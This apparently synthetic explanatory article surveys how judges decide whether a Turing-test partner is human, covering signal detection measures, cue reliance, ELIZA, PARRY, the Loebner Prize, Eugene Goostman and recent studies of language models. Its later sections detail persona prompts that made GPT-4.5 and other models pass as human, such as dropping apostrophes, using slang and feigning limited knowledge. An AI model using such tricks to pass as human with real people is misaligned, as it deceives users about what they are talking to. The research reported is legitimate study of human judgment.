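# What cues judges rely on when deciding whether a conversational partner is human

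## How do researchers find out what a judge goes by?

In a Turing test, a person has a text conversation with a hidden partner and then says whether the partner is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to deserve discussion. People have since run it as a public contest and as a controlled experiment, and the result that usually gets attention is the percentage of conversations in which judges mistook the machine for a human. That percentage doesn't show how the judges decided. A judge may go by a spelling mistake, a joke, an evaded question or a feeling they can't put into words, and researchers need separate methods to find out which.

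### The game and its two formats

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides the players' voices, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The sample answer to the sum comes after thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and researchers still do. "Judge" is a plainer word for the interrogator, whose job is to give a verdict.

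In a three-party test, the form most people now call standard, the judge talks to one human and one machine and decides which is human. The machine's win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge picks it as the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. The witness's pass rate is the share of conversations in which the judge says yes. Turing knew both forms. Turing's 1950 paper likens the two-party form, in which one player is left out, to an oral examination. In 1952, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, Turing described a jury whose members each question one hidden player. Turing also saw that jurors afraid of looking foolish might call every witness a machine.

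The two-party form is easier to run, and its result does not depend on how human a rival witness seems. The three-party form lets the judge compare two witnesses, knowing that exactly one is human. A few researchers have used both. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a single-chat test and a dual-chat test in which the judge and the human witness earned a bonus whenever the judge was right.

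### Thirty per cent and fifty per cent

Turing did not say how often a machine must fool its judges to pass his test. The often-quoted 30% comes from his forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test, in which the percentage and time limit are adjustable, from the forecast, in which they are fixed. A machine that fooled 30% of its judges around 2000 would have fulfilled the forecast, even though most judges would still have identified it correctly. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), a study that asked visitors at a science festival to tell machine-written art criticism from the human kind, mistakenly gives 30% as Turing's own condition for passing.

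The usual benchmark today is 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, adopt it for that reason and call the 30% figure arbitrary. Bored judges guessing at random would also produce 50%, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. Judges called ELIZA human in only 22% of conversations, so they were not guessing at random.

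The 50% benchmark has a more serious problem in a two-party test, because judges don't have to answer "human" half the time. In the same experiment, judges called the language model GPT-4 human in 54% of conversations, which is above the benchmark, but they called real humans human in 67%. That gap is too large to attribute comfortably to chance (p = 0.017). As a group, the judges could tell GPT-4 from a person slightly better than chance, so the paper's title overstates its result.

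### How well judges tell the two apart

What the 50% mark misses is the comparison with real humans, and a standard tool of psychology, signal detection theory, supplies it. Suppose each witness leaves the judge with an impression of humanness, strong or weak. Impressions of humans scatter in a bell curve around one average and impressions of machines around another, and the judge says "human" whenever an impression clears some threshold. The sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of the curves' spread. For a two-party test:

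d′ = z(share of humans judged human) − z(share of machines judged human)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The judge's threshold shifts both terms by the same amount, and the subtraction removes it. The 2024 pass rates give these values:

| Witness | Judged human | z | d′ (against humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
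| Human | 67% | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | −0.77 | 1.21 |

A d′ of 0 would mean that judges could not separate the two at all. At 0.34 the bell curves for humans and GPT-4 overlap almost entirely, and at 1.21 those for humans and ELIZA stand well apart. (The difference between the two GPT models is within the range of chance.)

A more suspicious set of judges might call only 45% of humans human, and 32% of GPT-4 witnesses. GPT-4 would then fall far short of the 50% mark, but d′ would still be 0.34, because the judges would be no better at telling GPT-4 from humans. They would only have raised their threshold for answering "human". The criterion, c, measures that threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines it as minus half the sum of the two z values. For humans and GPT-4 in the real data, c is −0.27, a lean towards answering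 "human". A positive c is a lean towards answering "machine", and Turing's embarrassed jurors would have a large one.

Each judge in the 2024 experiment held one conversation, so these values describe the whole pool, in which some judges may have been much better than others. That fits Turing's wording reasonably well. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) interprets the "average interrogator" in Turing's forecast as an abstraction computed from many people's verdicts.

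A three-party verdict needs different arithmetic, because the judge now holds two impressions at once and picks the stronger. The difference between them averages d′, but both impressions vary, so the difference has a spread √2 times as wide as either one alone. Working back from the share of correct picks:

d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

This assumes that judges don't favor the left or right side of the screen. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulae for the common kinds of task.

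In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave GPT-4.5 a persona prompt, which is a set of instructions that supplies a character and a manner of writing. Judges picked the model over the real human in 73% of rounds, so their accuracy was 27%. The z value of 0.27 is −0.61, and multiplying it by 1.41 gives a d′ of about −0.9.

Guessing would have given a d′ of 0. Judges at −0.87 separated humans from GPT-4.5 almost as consistently as they separated humans from ELIZA in the same study (77% accuracy, d′ about 1.0), but with the labels reversed. Both 0 and −0.87 count as a pass under the 50% rule. Judges at 0 may have had no cues to use, but those at −0.87 must have noticed differences between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses and taken them as signs of humanity.

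### Cues that judges trust and cues that work

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked mainly on perception, gave his field a way to describe this sort of error in the middle of the last century. He pictured a person using observable cues, as though looking through a lens, to judge something they cannot observe directly. A forecaster, for example, cannot see tomorrow's weather but can read today's temperature. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard statement of the idea. The model compares the links between each cue and the truth, called ecological validities, with the links between each cue and the person's judgment, called cue utilization. Accuracy depends on how well the two sets of links match.

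In a Turing test the truth is what the witness really is, and a cue is any feature of the conversation that a judge could use. Cue validity is how well a cue separates real humans from machines. Cue reliance is how strongly it sways verdicts. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example of 200 two-party conversations, half with humans and half with machines:

| Cue | Humans showing it | Machines showing it | Judged human when present | Judged human when absent |
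|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 75% | 45% |
| Dodging a direct question | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 54% | 58% |

Typing errors don't help judges tell humans from machines in these conversations, perhaps because someone has instructed the machines to make them. A judge who went by typing errors alone would be right in 100 of the 200 conversations, which is no better than chance. Even so, typing errors raise the chance of a "human" verdict by 30 percentage points. Dodging questions is a fairly good sign of a machine, but judges barely react to it. A judge who called every partner who dodged questions a machine, and everyone else human, would be right in 130 conversations.

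Real judges make both mistakes. In 1955, Kenneth Hammond became the first to apply the lens model outside the study of perception. He used it to study how ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reports that some clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones.

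A pass rate does not show why a machine passed for human. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that judges can fail because machine and human text really are alike, so no valid cue exists, or because valid cues exist and the judges misuse them. In the second case, a better judge could still catch the machine.

### Four ways to measure reliance

Cue validity is easier to measure than reliance, because the experimenter knows who was human and can count how often each cue came from a human. Researchers have to learn about reliance from the judges, and they do this in four ways.

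Researchers can read the transcripts and sort the judges' questions into types, such as small talk, arithmetic or questions about feelings. This shows what judges thought worth testing, but not which part of an answer swayed them, or whether the answer swayed them at all. For example, a judge who types "you're a bot" has probably already decided. Sorting also takes some interpretation. When two people independently labelled the same 100 games for Jones and Bergen's 2024 study, their question labels agreed at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

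Researchers can also ask judges for their reasons and sort these into categories. Stated reasons show which cues judges noticed and can put into words, but not whether those cues produced the verdict, since people often decide on a hunch and explain it afterwards. Agreement between the two labellers was lower for reasons, at 0.49, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

A third approach is to change the witness and see whether verdicts change. This is the only approach that gives direct evidence of cause, and only for whatever was changed. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) made AI teammates either supportive or contrarian, then used participants' ratings to check that they had noticed the difference. A persona prompt is much less precise. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, one raised GPT-4.5's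 win rate from 36% to 73%, but it altered the model's apparent age, slang and interests together, so the increase can't be attributed to any single cue. Even an experiment that isolates one cue doesn't show how much that cue matters in ordinary conversations, where it may seldom appear.

The last method is to fit a statistical model that predicts verdicts from measurable features of the text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, did this with online self-descriptions that people read but could not reply to. One regression predicted whether readers would call a text machine-made, and a second used the same features to predict whether it was. The two sets of weights correspond to the two halves of the lens, with the first showing which features went with readers' verdicts and the second showing which went with actual machine authorship.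 The method can reveal cues that judges use but would never report. However, it misses features that nobody measured, and it has difficulty separating the effects of features that occur together, as slang and loose punctuation tend to. Jakesch and colleagues' model correctly predicted 57.6% of verdicts on texts held back from the fitting, compared with about half by guessing, so it left much of what influenced those readers unexplained.

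The researchers then used such models to choose machine-written texts that should look human, and new readers did call those texts human more often. This is better evidence than the regression alone, though the chosen texts may also have differed in other ways.

Combining methods helps more than refining any one of them. Zhao and colleagues fitted verdicts to twelve features of short written answers and also coded the judges' explanations, which let them check what people said they used against what predicted their choices. (Their d′ values leave out the √2 correction for two-way choices, so they run about 1.4 times as high as the formula above would give.)

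### Human, intelligent, minded

All of these methods are used to explain why a judge decides that a witness is human. People discussing the Turing test easily confuse this verdict with two others, that the witness is intelligent and that it has a mind. Crediting something with thoughts, feelings or consciousness is called attribution of mind. A judge can attribute a mind to a witness, or think it intelligent, without thinking it human.

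Turing recognized that a machine might think without passing for human. Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, and a machine might likewise fail to pass for a man because it thinks very differently. Turing called this a very strong objection to his game, and answered only that it wouldn't apply to a machine that did play well. He therefore treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Kabbach argues that the game rewards normal human behaviour, including mistakes, so a witness that spells perfectly and knows everything may lose by being too good. Jones and Bergen suggest in their 2026 paper that the game measures humanlikeness, and intelligence only indirectly.

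Whether a conversational partner has a mind is a further question. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that talks just as people do but has no intelligence or mind, and many philosophers think the mere possibility of such a machine shows that no conversation could settle the question. James Moor defends the Turing test more modestly, as inductive evidence of thinking rather than a definition of it. Turing wanted to leave consciousness out altogether. He accepted that it held mysteries but doubted that anyone had to solve them first.

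Researchers record whether judges think their partner is human, but seldom ask whether they think it is clever or feels anything. In 2024, judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of conversations, but nobody asked them the other two questions. We therefore need a further premise to infer what drives those two judgments from what sways the first.

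## What did judges go by in the Loebner Prize and other early contests?

The first programs to hold typed conversations understood very little of them, so their programmers looked for roles in which that wouldn't show. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT and described in 1966, searched each typed sentence for keywords. When it found one, it split the sentence, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a ready-made frame, so it might answer "I am unhappy with my job" with "How long have you been unhappy with your job?" If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on."

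Weizenbaum's best-known script made ELIZA act as a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions. The role was practical because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. People confided in the program, and some credited it with understanding. But nobody asked them to decide whether they were typing to a person, so their reactions are poor evidence of how judges make that decision.

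### Psychiatrists and PARRY

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built PARRY at Stanford in the early 1970s to simulate a paranoid patient. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* that the program checked every input for signs of hostile intent. Insults, including implied ones such as a question about the patient's sex life, raised a variable called anger. Threats raised one called fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly or neutral input let all three fall. PARRY then picked a reply from prewritten lists according to the topic and the levels of the three variables. High anger, for instance, led to a hostile retort. In one interview, the patient "Harold Smith" mentions that it bothers him when people stare. The doctor asks why they stare, and he replies, "What about my looks?" The reply doesn't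 answer the question, but its touchiness suits a paranoid patient.

Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a computer, and asked them which one. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right. They put the same question to 100 computer scientists, of whom 67 answered and 32 were right. Overall, 53 of the 108 answers were right, about what guessing would produce (d′ was almost exactly zero).

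The test was easier on PARRY than those figures suggest. These judges only read conversations, and the people who had held them had no reason to set traps. Colby and Hilf kept the interviewers in the dark on purpose, to avoid irrelevant questions, and they conceded that PARRY would fail if people expert in both psychiatry and computing could question it themselves. (Colby later had ten psychiatrists interview both PARRY and a patient and say which was which. Five got it right, but ten judges are too few to show much.)

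In a follow-up, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, Colby and Hilf (1973) had PARRY print its stock replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Sixty-nine psychiatrists compared these transcripts with real patients', and 34 picked out the machine, again no better than chance. Yet psychiatrists in the same mailing rated the random version well above the patients for failure to understand, disordered thought and bizarreness. They could see the difference, but they expected paranoid patients to talk strangely and had no particular reason to attribute the strangeness to a machine. In the lens model's terms, incoherence was a valid cue that the judges noticed but did not rely on.

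Weizenbaum parodied the PARRY tests with a program that simulated infantile autism by never replying. He wrote that it had the advantage of running on a typewriter with no computer attached. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the Harvard computer scientist Shieber (1994) uses the term "PARRY's finesse" for giving a program a character from whom people expect failures, so that the failures don't count against the program.

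### The first Loebner Prize

Shieber had seen the trick win the first Loebner Prize, where he was a referee, at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had offered $1,500 for the best program of the year and, reportedly, $100,000 for the first to pass a full Turing test.

The prize committee, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired and on which Weizenbaum sat, knew that no program of the day could pass an open test. It therefore added two restrictions. Judges had to keep to a single topic for each witness, human or machine, and they had to respond naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee and the referees had some difficulty deciding what the second rule allowed. One suggestion was to permit whatever a person might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether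 Washington has any zoos, but not whether it is bigger than a breadbasket.

The committee found its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. It had planned for six programs and four human witnesses, but rented computers failed and only two of the humans could take part. The delay also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Judges ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line through the ranking between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. Only the average rank decided the prize, but the line records each judge's verdict on whether a witness was human.

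On average, both humans ranked above all six programs. By Shieber's count, judges mistook a program for a human in 8 of 60 cases and a human for a program in 3 of 20. Robert Epstein, who organized the event, counted two judges who mistook a human for a program. Shieber's figures give a d′ of about 2.1, so as a group these untrained judges separated people from programs quite well, even though the rules forbade their best questions.

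Five of the eight mistakes concerned a single program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, which won the $1,500 prize. Half of the judges took it for human. Weintraub (1992) published the winning session in *Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies Turing Test Transcript for Terminal 5*. In the passages that Shieber quotes from it, the program mostly uses ELIZA's method, and the method is easy to spot. When one judge admitted to not understanding a question and added that poets are whimsical in a way most people aren't, the program repeated the whole sentence with "How do you know" in front of it. Its text also contained misspellings and stray characters, as if from a careless typist, and Shieber lists random typing errors among the superficial tricks that the contest rewarded.

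Weintraub's program had a clever topic, "whimsical conversation". A non sequitur is a mistake in a conversation about Burgundy wine, another program's topic, but in whimsical conversation it may be a joke. When the program happened to print something apt, a judge could take it for real wit. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it word for word. When Shieber pointed out that this broke the rule against trickery, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rule. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

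The other three mistakes involved programs with a similar excuse. Two judges thought Colby's new entry, a character with relationship troubles, was human, and one thought the same of a simulated seven-year-old.

Three judges placed Cynthia Clay, a human witness who had chosen Shakespeare as her topic, among the machines. At least one did so because "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". When a judge asked Clay why people had been calling Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", she typed "His brooding" and steered the conversation back to Shakespeare. It is hard to imagine any of the six programs managing that, so Clay's conversations contained good evidence that she was human, but at least one judge gave more weight to how much she knew. The judges ranked Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing, as the most human witness.

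The judges who mistook Clay for a machine may have helped the programs. The organizers had told them that at least two witnesses were human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who called Clay a machine had to call some program human to follow the instructions. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that three of the five judges who thought PC Therapist was human had ranked it above at least one real person. Even on his account, one or two of the eight errors may come from the scoring rule rather than anything a program did.

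Shieber's main complaint was that an annual prize rewards tricks. He imagined a yearly prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner has big springs on his shoes, and because a year is too short to invent the aerofoil, everybody else builds bigger springs. Dennett accepted that the contest would teach nobody much about AI for a long time, but he hoped to learn something about social psychology. Shieber doubted even this, since nobody had designed the event as a controlled experiment. His doubt was reasonable, because every witness had a different topic, so the 1991 results can't separate the effect of a program's whimsy from that of its programming, or the effect of Clay's expertise from that of anything else about the way Clay wrote.

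### Later contests and mistaken humans

By the late 1990s the organizers had dropped the topic restriction. *Human-Computer Conversation* explains that programs now had to be ready to talk about anything, and the rules controlled typing speed so that programs wouldn't give themselves away by typing too fast. CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, showed off the material its developers had loaded into it by expressing strong opinions on the news, including a story about a lesbian couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. It narrowly beat an Australian program that took the opposite approach, playing a 14-year-old girl stranded on an island and using the web to call for rescue, a role that explained why the program contained so little material.

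The contest ran every year until 2019, according to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that no program ever won the grand prize. A program called Elbot probably came closest in 2008, when it played a sarcastic robot and persuaded 3 of 12 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, dismissed the contest as a publicity stunt.

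The human witnesses also competed for the title of most human human. The writer Brian Christian, who won it in 2009, describes the experience in *The Most Human Human* (2011). The organizers had advised the witnesses simply to be themselves, but Christian planned how he would write. The judges could see each letter as a witness typed it, so he wrote the way people talk, breaking in and adding to what he had just said. Programs of that period waited for a complete message before they replied, and Christian wanted to break that rhythm. He also writes that the science-fiction writer Charles Platt won the title in 1994 by being, in Platt's words, "moody, irritable, and obnoxious". These are the two winners' own explanations. Neither could know what the judges were thinking, and a bad temper may have lost other witnesses as many votes as it won for Platt.

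Other human witnesses did much worse. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who ran a series of Turing tests from the University of Reading, collected transcripts in which judges had called a hidden human a machine. They call this error the confederate effect, after the Loebner Prize's word for a human witness. They examined each conversation in one set, from a June 2012 event at Bletchley Park, for whatever had misled the judge. This method can suggest causes but not establish them, because an answer that seems to have misled one judge may be just as common in conversations that judges got right. In another paper they printed conversations in which a hidden witness sent nothing and the judge could not say which witness was the machine.

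In September 2011, a technology festival in Guwahati, India, tested Cleverbot, a program by the British developer Rollo Carpenter. Cleverbot stores what people type to it and reuses their lines as replies, so it can sound like a person without understanding what that person meant. Thirty volunteers held four-minute conversations, half with Cleverbot and half with people, while an audience followed on large screens. Volunteers and audience then rated how human each partner had seemed. Across 1,334 votes, Cleverbot scored 59.3% and the real humans 63.3%. The narrow gap between the two scores is more impressive than Cleverbot's passing 50%, which news reports emphasized. But most of the voters had only watched and couldn't ask their own questions, and voters gave a rating rather than having to choose between "human" and "machine".

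Eugene Goostman got far more attention. Three programmers, Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, began work on it in Saint Petersburg in 2001 and gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. It came second in the Loebner Prize in 2005 and 2008, and convinced 29% of the judges at the Bletchley Park event in 2012. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) reports that it convinced 33% at another University of Reading contest in June 2014. That was 10 of the 30 judges, after five-minute conversations. Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test because it had exceeded 30%, a figure from Turing's forecast that Turing never offered as a pass mark.

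Critics focused on Eugene's persona as a 13-year-old boy. Veselov had been open about why he chose it: a boy that age can claim to know anything, and nobody is surprised when he doesn't. Eugene was also supposed to be writing in a second language, which excused his grammatical mistakes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried a version that was online at the time and asked how many legs a camel has. The program replied that it was something between two and four, maybe three, and then asked what Aaronson did for a living. This answer would clearly be a failure if an adult gave it, but a 13-year-old might just be cheeky. Aaronson knew that he was typing to a program and could keep pressing, whereas the judges had only five minutes to decide.

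Nobody at the contest entered the same program with the persona of a British adult, so it is impossible to tell how many of the ten votes Eugene would have received without the character's age and nationality.

### Which faults gave programs away

A contest result doesn't show which of a program's faults bothered the judges. Ayşe Pınar Saygın tried to find out from Loebner Prize transcripts, and *Pragmatics in human-computer conversations* (Saygin and Cicekli, 2002) brought this work to a wider readership. Saygın started from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people expect each other to cooperate when they talk. Grice divided this expectation into four maxims. Speakers should be relevant (relation), give as much information as the other person needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have reason to believe (quality), and be clear and orderly (manner). When somebody seems to break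 a maxim, the listener looks for a reason. If a friend answers a question about dinner by mentioning the time, you work out that it's late. Saygın wanted to know what people conclude when the speaker is a computer.

*Turing Test and Conversation* (Saygın, 1999) describes the survey, which used 14 excerpts from the contests of 1994 to 1999 and 87 adult readers, about nine in ten of whom had learned English as a second language. One questionnaire asked whether each speaker had broken a maxim. The other revealed which speaker was the computer and asked whether its behaviour was human-like. One group of 44 readers answered the questions about maxims first, with no hint that computers were involved. The other 43 answered them second. The table gives the share of each group who agreed that the computer's behaviour was human-like.

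| What the program did | Main breach | Maxims first | Computers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a janitor, answered a sympathetic judge with angry denials of theft | Manner | 98% | 78% |
| As the same janitor, swore at a judge | Manner | 75% | 63% |
| Refused to give its name or a reason | Quantity (too little) and manner | 36% | 35% |
| Defined the Internet as a Canadian comedy show | Quality and relation | 15% | 17% |
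| Recited the borders of Western Australia to someone who came from Perth | Quantity (too much) | 10% | 15% |
| Answered a question about typing speed with a remark on how fast men and women run | Relation | 5% | 12% |

Irrelevant replies made a program seem least human. Readers who called a reply irrelevant usually also said that the computer hadn't understood the question, and they were right about these programs. The lecture on Western Australia seemed almost as unlike a human reply, although all of it was relevant and correct. Saygın connects it with Cynthia Clay, whose command of Shakespeare made her seem like a computer in 1991. Giving too little information had no clear effect. The effect of false replies was also unclear, because those in the excerpts always had some other fault as well.

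Breaches of manner had the opposite effect. Grice's maxim of manner concerns clarity, but Saygın's question about it also covered rudeness, overreaction and inappropriate behaviour. The janitor is clear but furious. Of the 39 readers in the first group who found his denials human-like, 36 also said that the computer displayed emotions. The program that wouldn't give its name was unclear without being angry, and it did much worse. So it was the janitor's temper that helped him, and nothing in the survey suggests that being unclear would help on its own.

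There are reasons to be cautious about these percentages. The readers knew which speaker was the computer, so they were rating its imitation of a person rather than deciding whether it was human. The percentage for each kind of fault comes from one or two excerpts, and the programs that produced them differed in many other ways. Saygın also left out most garbled text, so the survey can't show how much bad grammar lowered a program's ratings.

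Readers who did not yet know about the computers still saw that something was wrong, and in notes on their questionnaires they explained it in human terms. They wrote that a speaker must be on drugs, confused or mentally ill. Three of them independently thought a program that kept repeating phrases about rain was a child. The readers were making the same kind of excuse for the programs that Colby and Veselov had built into theirs. A judge in a Turing test knows that a strange reply may come from a machine, and is therefore harder to satisfy.

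An excuse could still help when readers knew they were looking at a computer. One of the 14 excerpts came from a later whimsical program by Weintraub. In the first group, 83% of readers marked its replies as irrelevant, close to the 90% for the remark about runners. But only 45% said the program's replies were not human-like, compared with 80% for the remark about runners.

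## How often do judges take a language model for a person, and what changes the rate?

ELIZA, PARRY and Eugene Goostman needed a character because they could keep up only a small part of a conversation. A large language model, trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage will continue, can reply sensibly to almost anything a judge types. Even so, judges' verdicts depend heavily on the character the model plays. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran three studies with five-minute conversations, using a written prompt to steer each model. Changing the prompt could turn a model that judges usually identified as a machine into one that they usually took for a person.

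### Forty-five versions on a public website

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen ran a two-party test on a public website and recruited players through social media. The judge sent the first message and had five minutes, with each message limited to 300 characters. The witness was another visitor, ELIZA, or one of 45 language-model configurations. Each configuration combined a model (GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5) with a prompt and a temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The software delayed each machine reply by about a third of a second per character so that judges couldn't identify a machine by its speed.

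The site's 1,979 players completed 6,845 games. Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 of them, leaving out most of the others because the judge had just met three machines in a row and might have stopped expecting a person. Real humans passed in 66% of their games and ELIZA in 22%. GPT-4 passed in 6% to 49.7% of games, depending on its prompt. With a prompt from an earlier online game, *Human or Not?*, it passed in 21%. GPT-3.5 passed in at most 20%, slightly less often than ELIZA.

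Judges took the best GPT-4 witness, codenamed Dragon, for a person 49.7% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. But they judged real people to be human 66% of the time, so they still told the two apart a little better than chance (d′ of about 0.4).

The bottom of the range is much less certain than the top because an algorithm sent more judges to the witnesses that were doing well. Dragon played 855 games, but the worst GPT-4 witness played only 18, so its 6% represents a single success.

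The better prompts are also hard to compare because judges improved with practice and Dragon's judges were mostly beginners. The judge had never played before in 709 of Dragon's 855 games, but in only 87 of the 446 games played by November, another GPT-4 witness. Over all games, judges took Dragon for a person 50% of the time and November 31% of the time. In judges' first games alone, the rates were 51% and 43%, a difference small enough to be chance. Dragon's higher overall rate was therefore probably due in part to less experienced judges rather than a better prompt.

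### Two controlled experiments

The 2024 experiment removed that problem by giving each judge only one game. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They assigned about 100 to be human witnesses and the rest to question GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or one of the humans, with about 100 games for each kind of witness. Both GPT models received the Dragon prompt, edited to make the character a Prolific worker. With this prompt, GPT-4 passed in 54% of games and GPT-3.5 in 50%.

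No model played without the character, so these figures can't show how much the character contributed. It is also unclear why GPT-3.5 did so much better than before. It had passed in 14% of its 28 games with the Dragon prompt on the public website, but in this study it passed in 50% of 101 games with nearly the same instructions. ELIZA and the real humans scored almost exactly what they had before, so the gap isn't just a matter of judges becoming more generous. The first figure is uncertain because it comes from only 28 games, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two studies may have used different releases of GPT-3.5.

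When Jones and Bergen published the experiment in June 2025, with Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor as co-authors, they added a repeat with undergraduates as judges. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, passed in 77% of games with the same prompt, compared with 54% for GPT-4. That gap overstates the advance, because the students were also readier to answer "human" in general, and called 71% of real people human. The d′ was about −0.2, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4, which means that judges found GPT-4o slightly more convincing than a person, after finding GPT-4 somewhat less so. Since both the model and the judges had changed, the improvement can't be credited entirely to the model.

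The third study used the three-party format, where a judge's general readiness to answer "human" doesn't affect the result. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *PNAS* in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers, who played 1,023 rounds of up to five minutes. Each person played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges held both conversations at once on a split screen and didn't find out after each round whether they had been right.

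Over four rounds, each judge talked with GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt, one of those two models without the prompt, and a weak opponent, either ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona. The same people judged models with and without the persona, so a difference between groups of judges can't explain the results.

| Machine witness | Win rate without persona | Win rate with persona |
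|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% (141 rounds) | 73% (254 rounds) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% (123 rounds) | 56% (247 rounds) |
| GPT-4o | 21% (125 rounds) | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% (133 rounds) | – |

The persona lowered d′ for GPT-4.5 from about 0.5 to about −0.9. The model's win rate rose among both the students (28% to 69%) and the Prolific workers (42% to 76%), so the effect doesn't depend on one unusual group of judges. A later version with fifteen-minute conversations also gave the persona to GPT-5, which won 59% of its rounds.

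GPT-4o passed in 77% of two-party games with a persona but won only 21% of three-party rounds without one. The change of format accounts for little of this. GPT-4o's two-party d′ of −0.2 corresponds to a three-party win rate of about 55%, roughly 34 points higher than the rate it achieved. The missing persona is the obvious explanation, though the two studies used different participants and nobody tested GPT-4o with and without a persona in the same experiment.

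### The nineteen-year-old

*The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), by Giunti and Garavaglia, reprints both of the prompts that GPT-4.5 received. Marco Giunti and Fabrizia Giulia Garavaglia are interested in how a prompt alters the calculations inside a model, and they use the Turing test result as an illustration of their theory, not as evidence for it. The prompt without a persona has 21 words. It announces a Turing test and gives the model the goal of convincing the judge that it is human. The persona prompt has 187 words. (Both versions also came with background information, such as the rules of the game, recent news and what participants were paid.)

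The persona is a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. The persona is "always very chill", has a dry sense of humour, and doesn't know much about the world or pretend to. Most replies should be under five words. They leave out apostrophes and never end a sentence with a full stop, use a little slang such as "fr" and "ngl", are only in American English, and sometimes ask a question back.

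This isn't the character that did best in the earlier studies. Dragon and the three-party persona have much in common, but their differences help narrow down what a successful persona needs.

| | Dragon (2023, adapted in 2024) | Three-party persona |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Young, sassy, flatters or teases the judge | 19, subdued, introverted |
| Effort | Barely tries to seem human | Barely tries to seem human |
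| Length | A word or two where that will do | Usually under five words |
| Punctuation | Very little, no apostrophes in shortened words | No final full stops, no apostrophes in shortened words |
| Spelling | Frequent typing errors, without overdoing it | No instruction |
| Swearing | Occasional | No instruction |
| Slang | A little, nothing dated | A little |
| Knowledge | Limited, and bad at maths | Limited |

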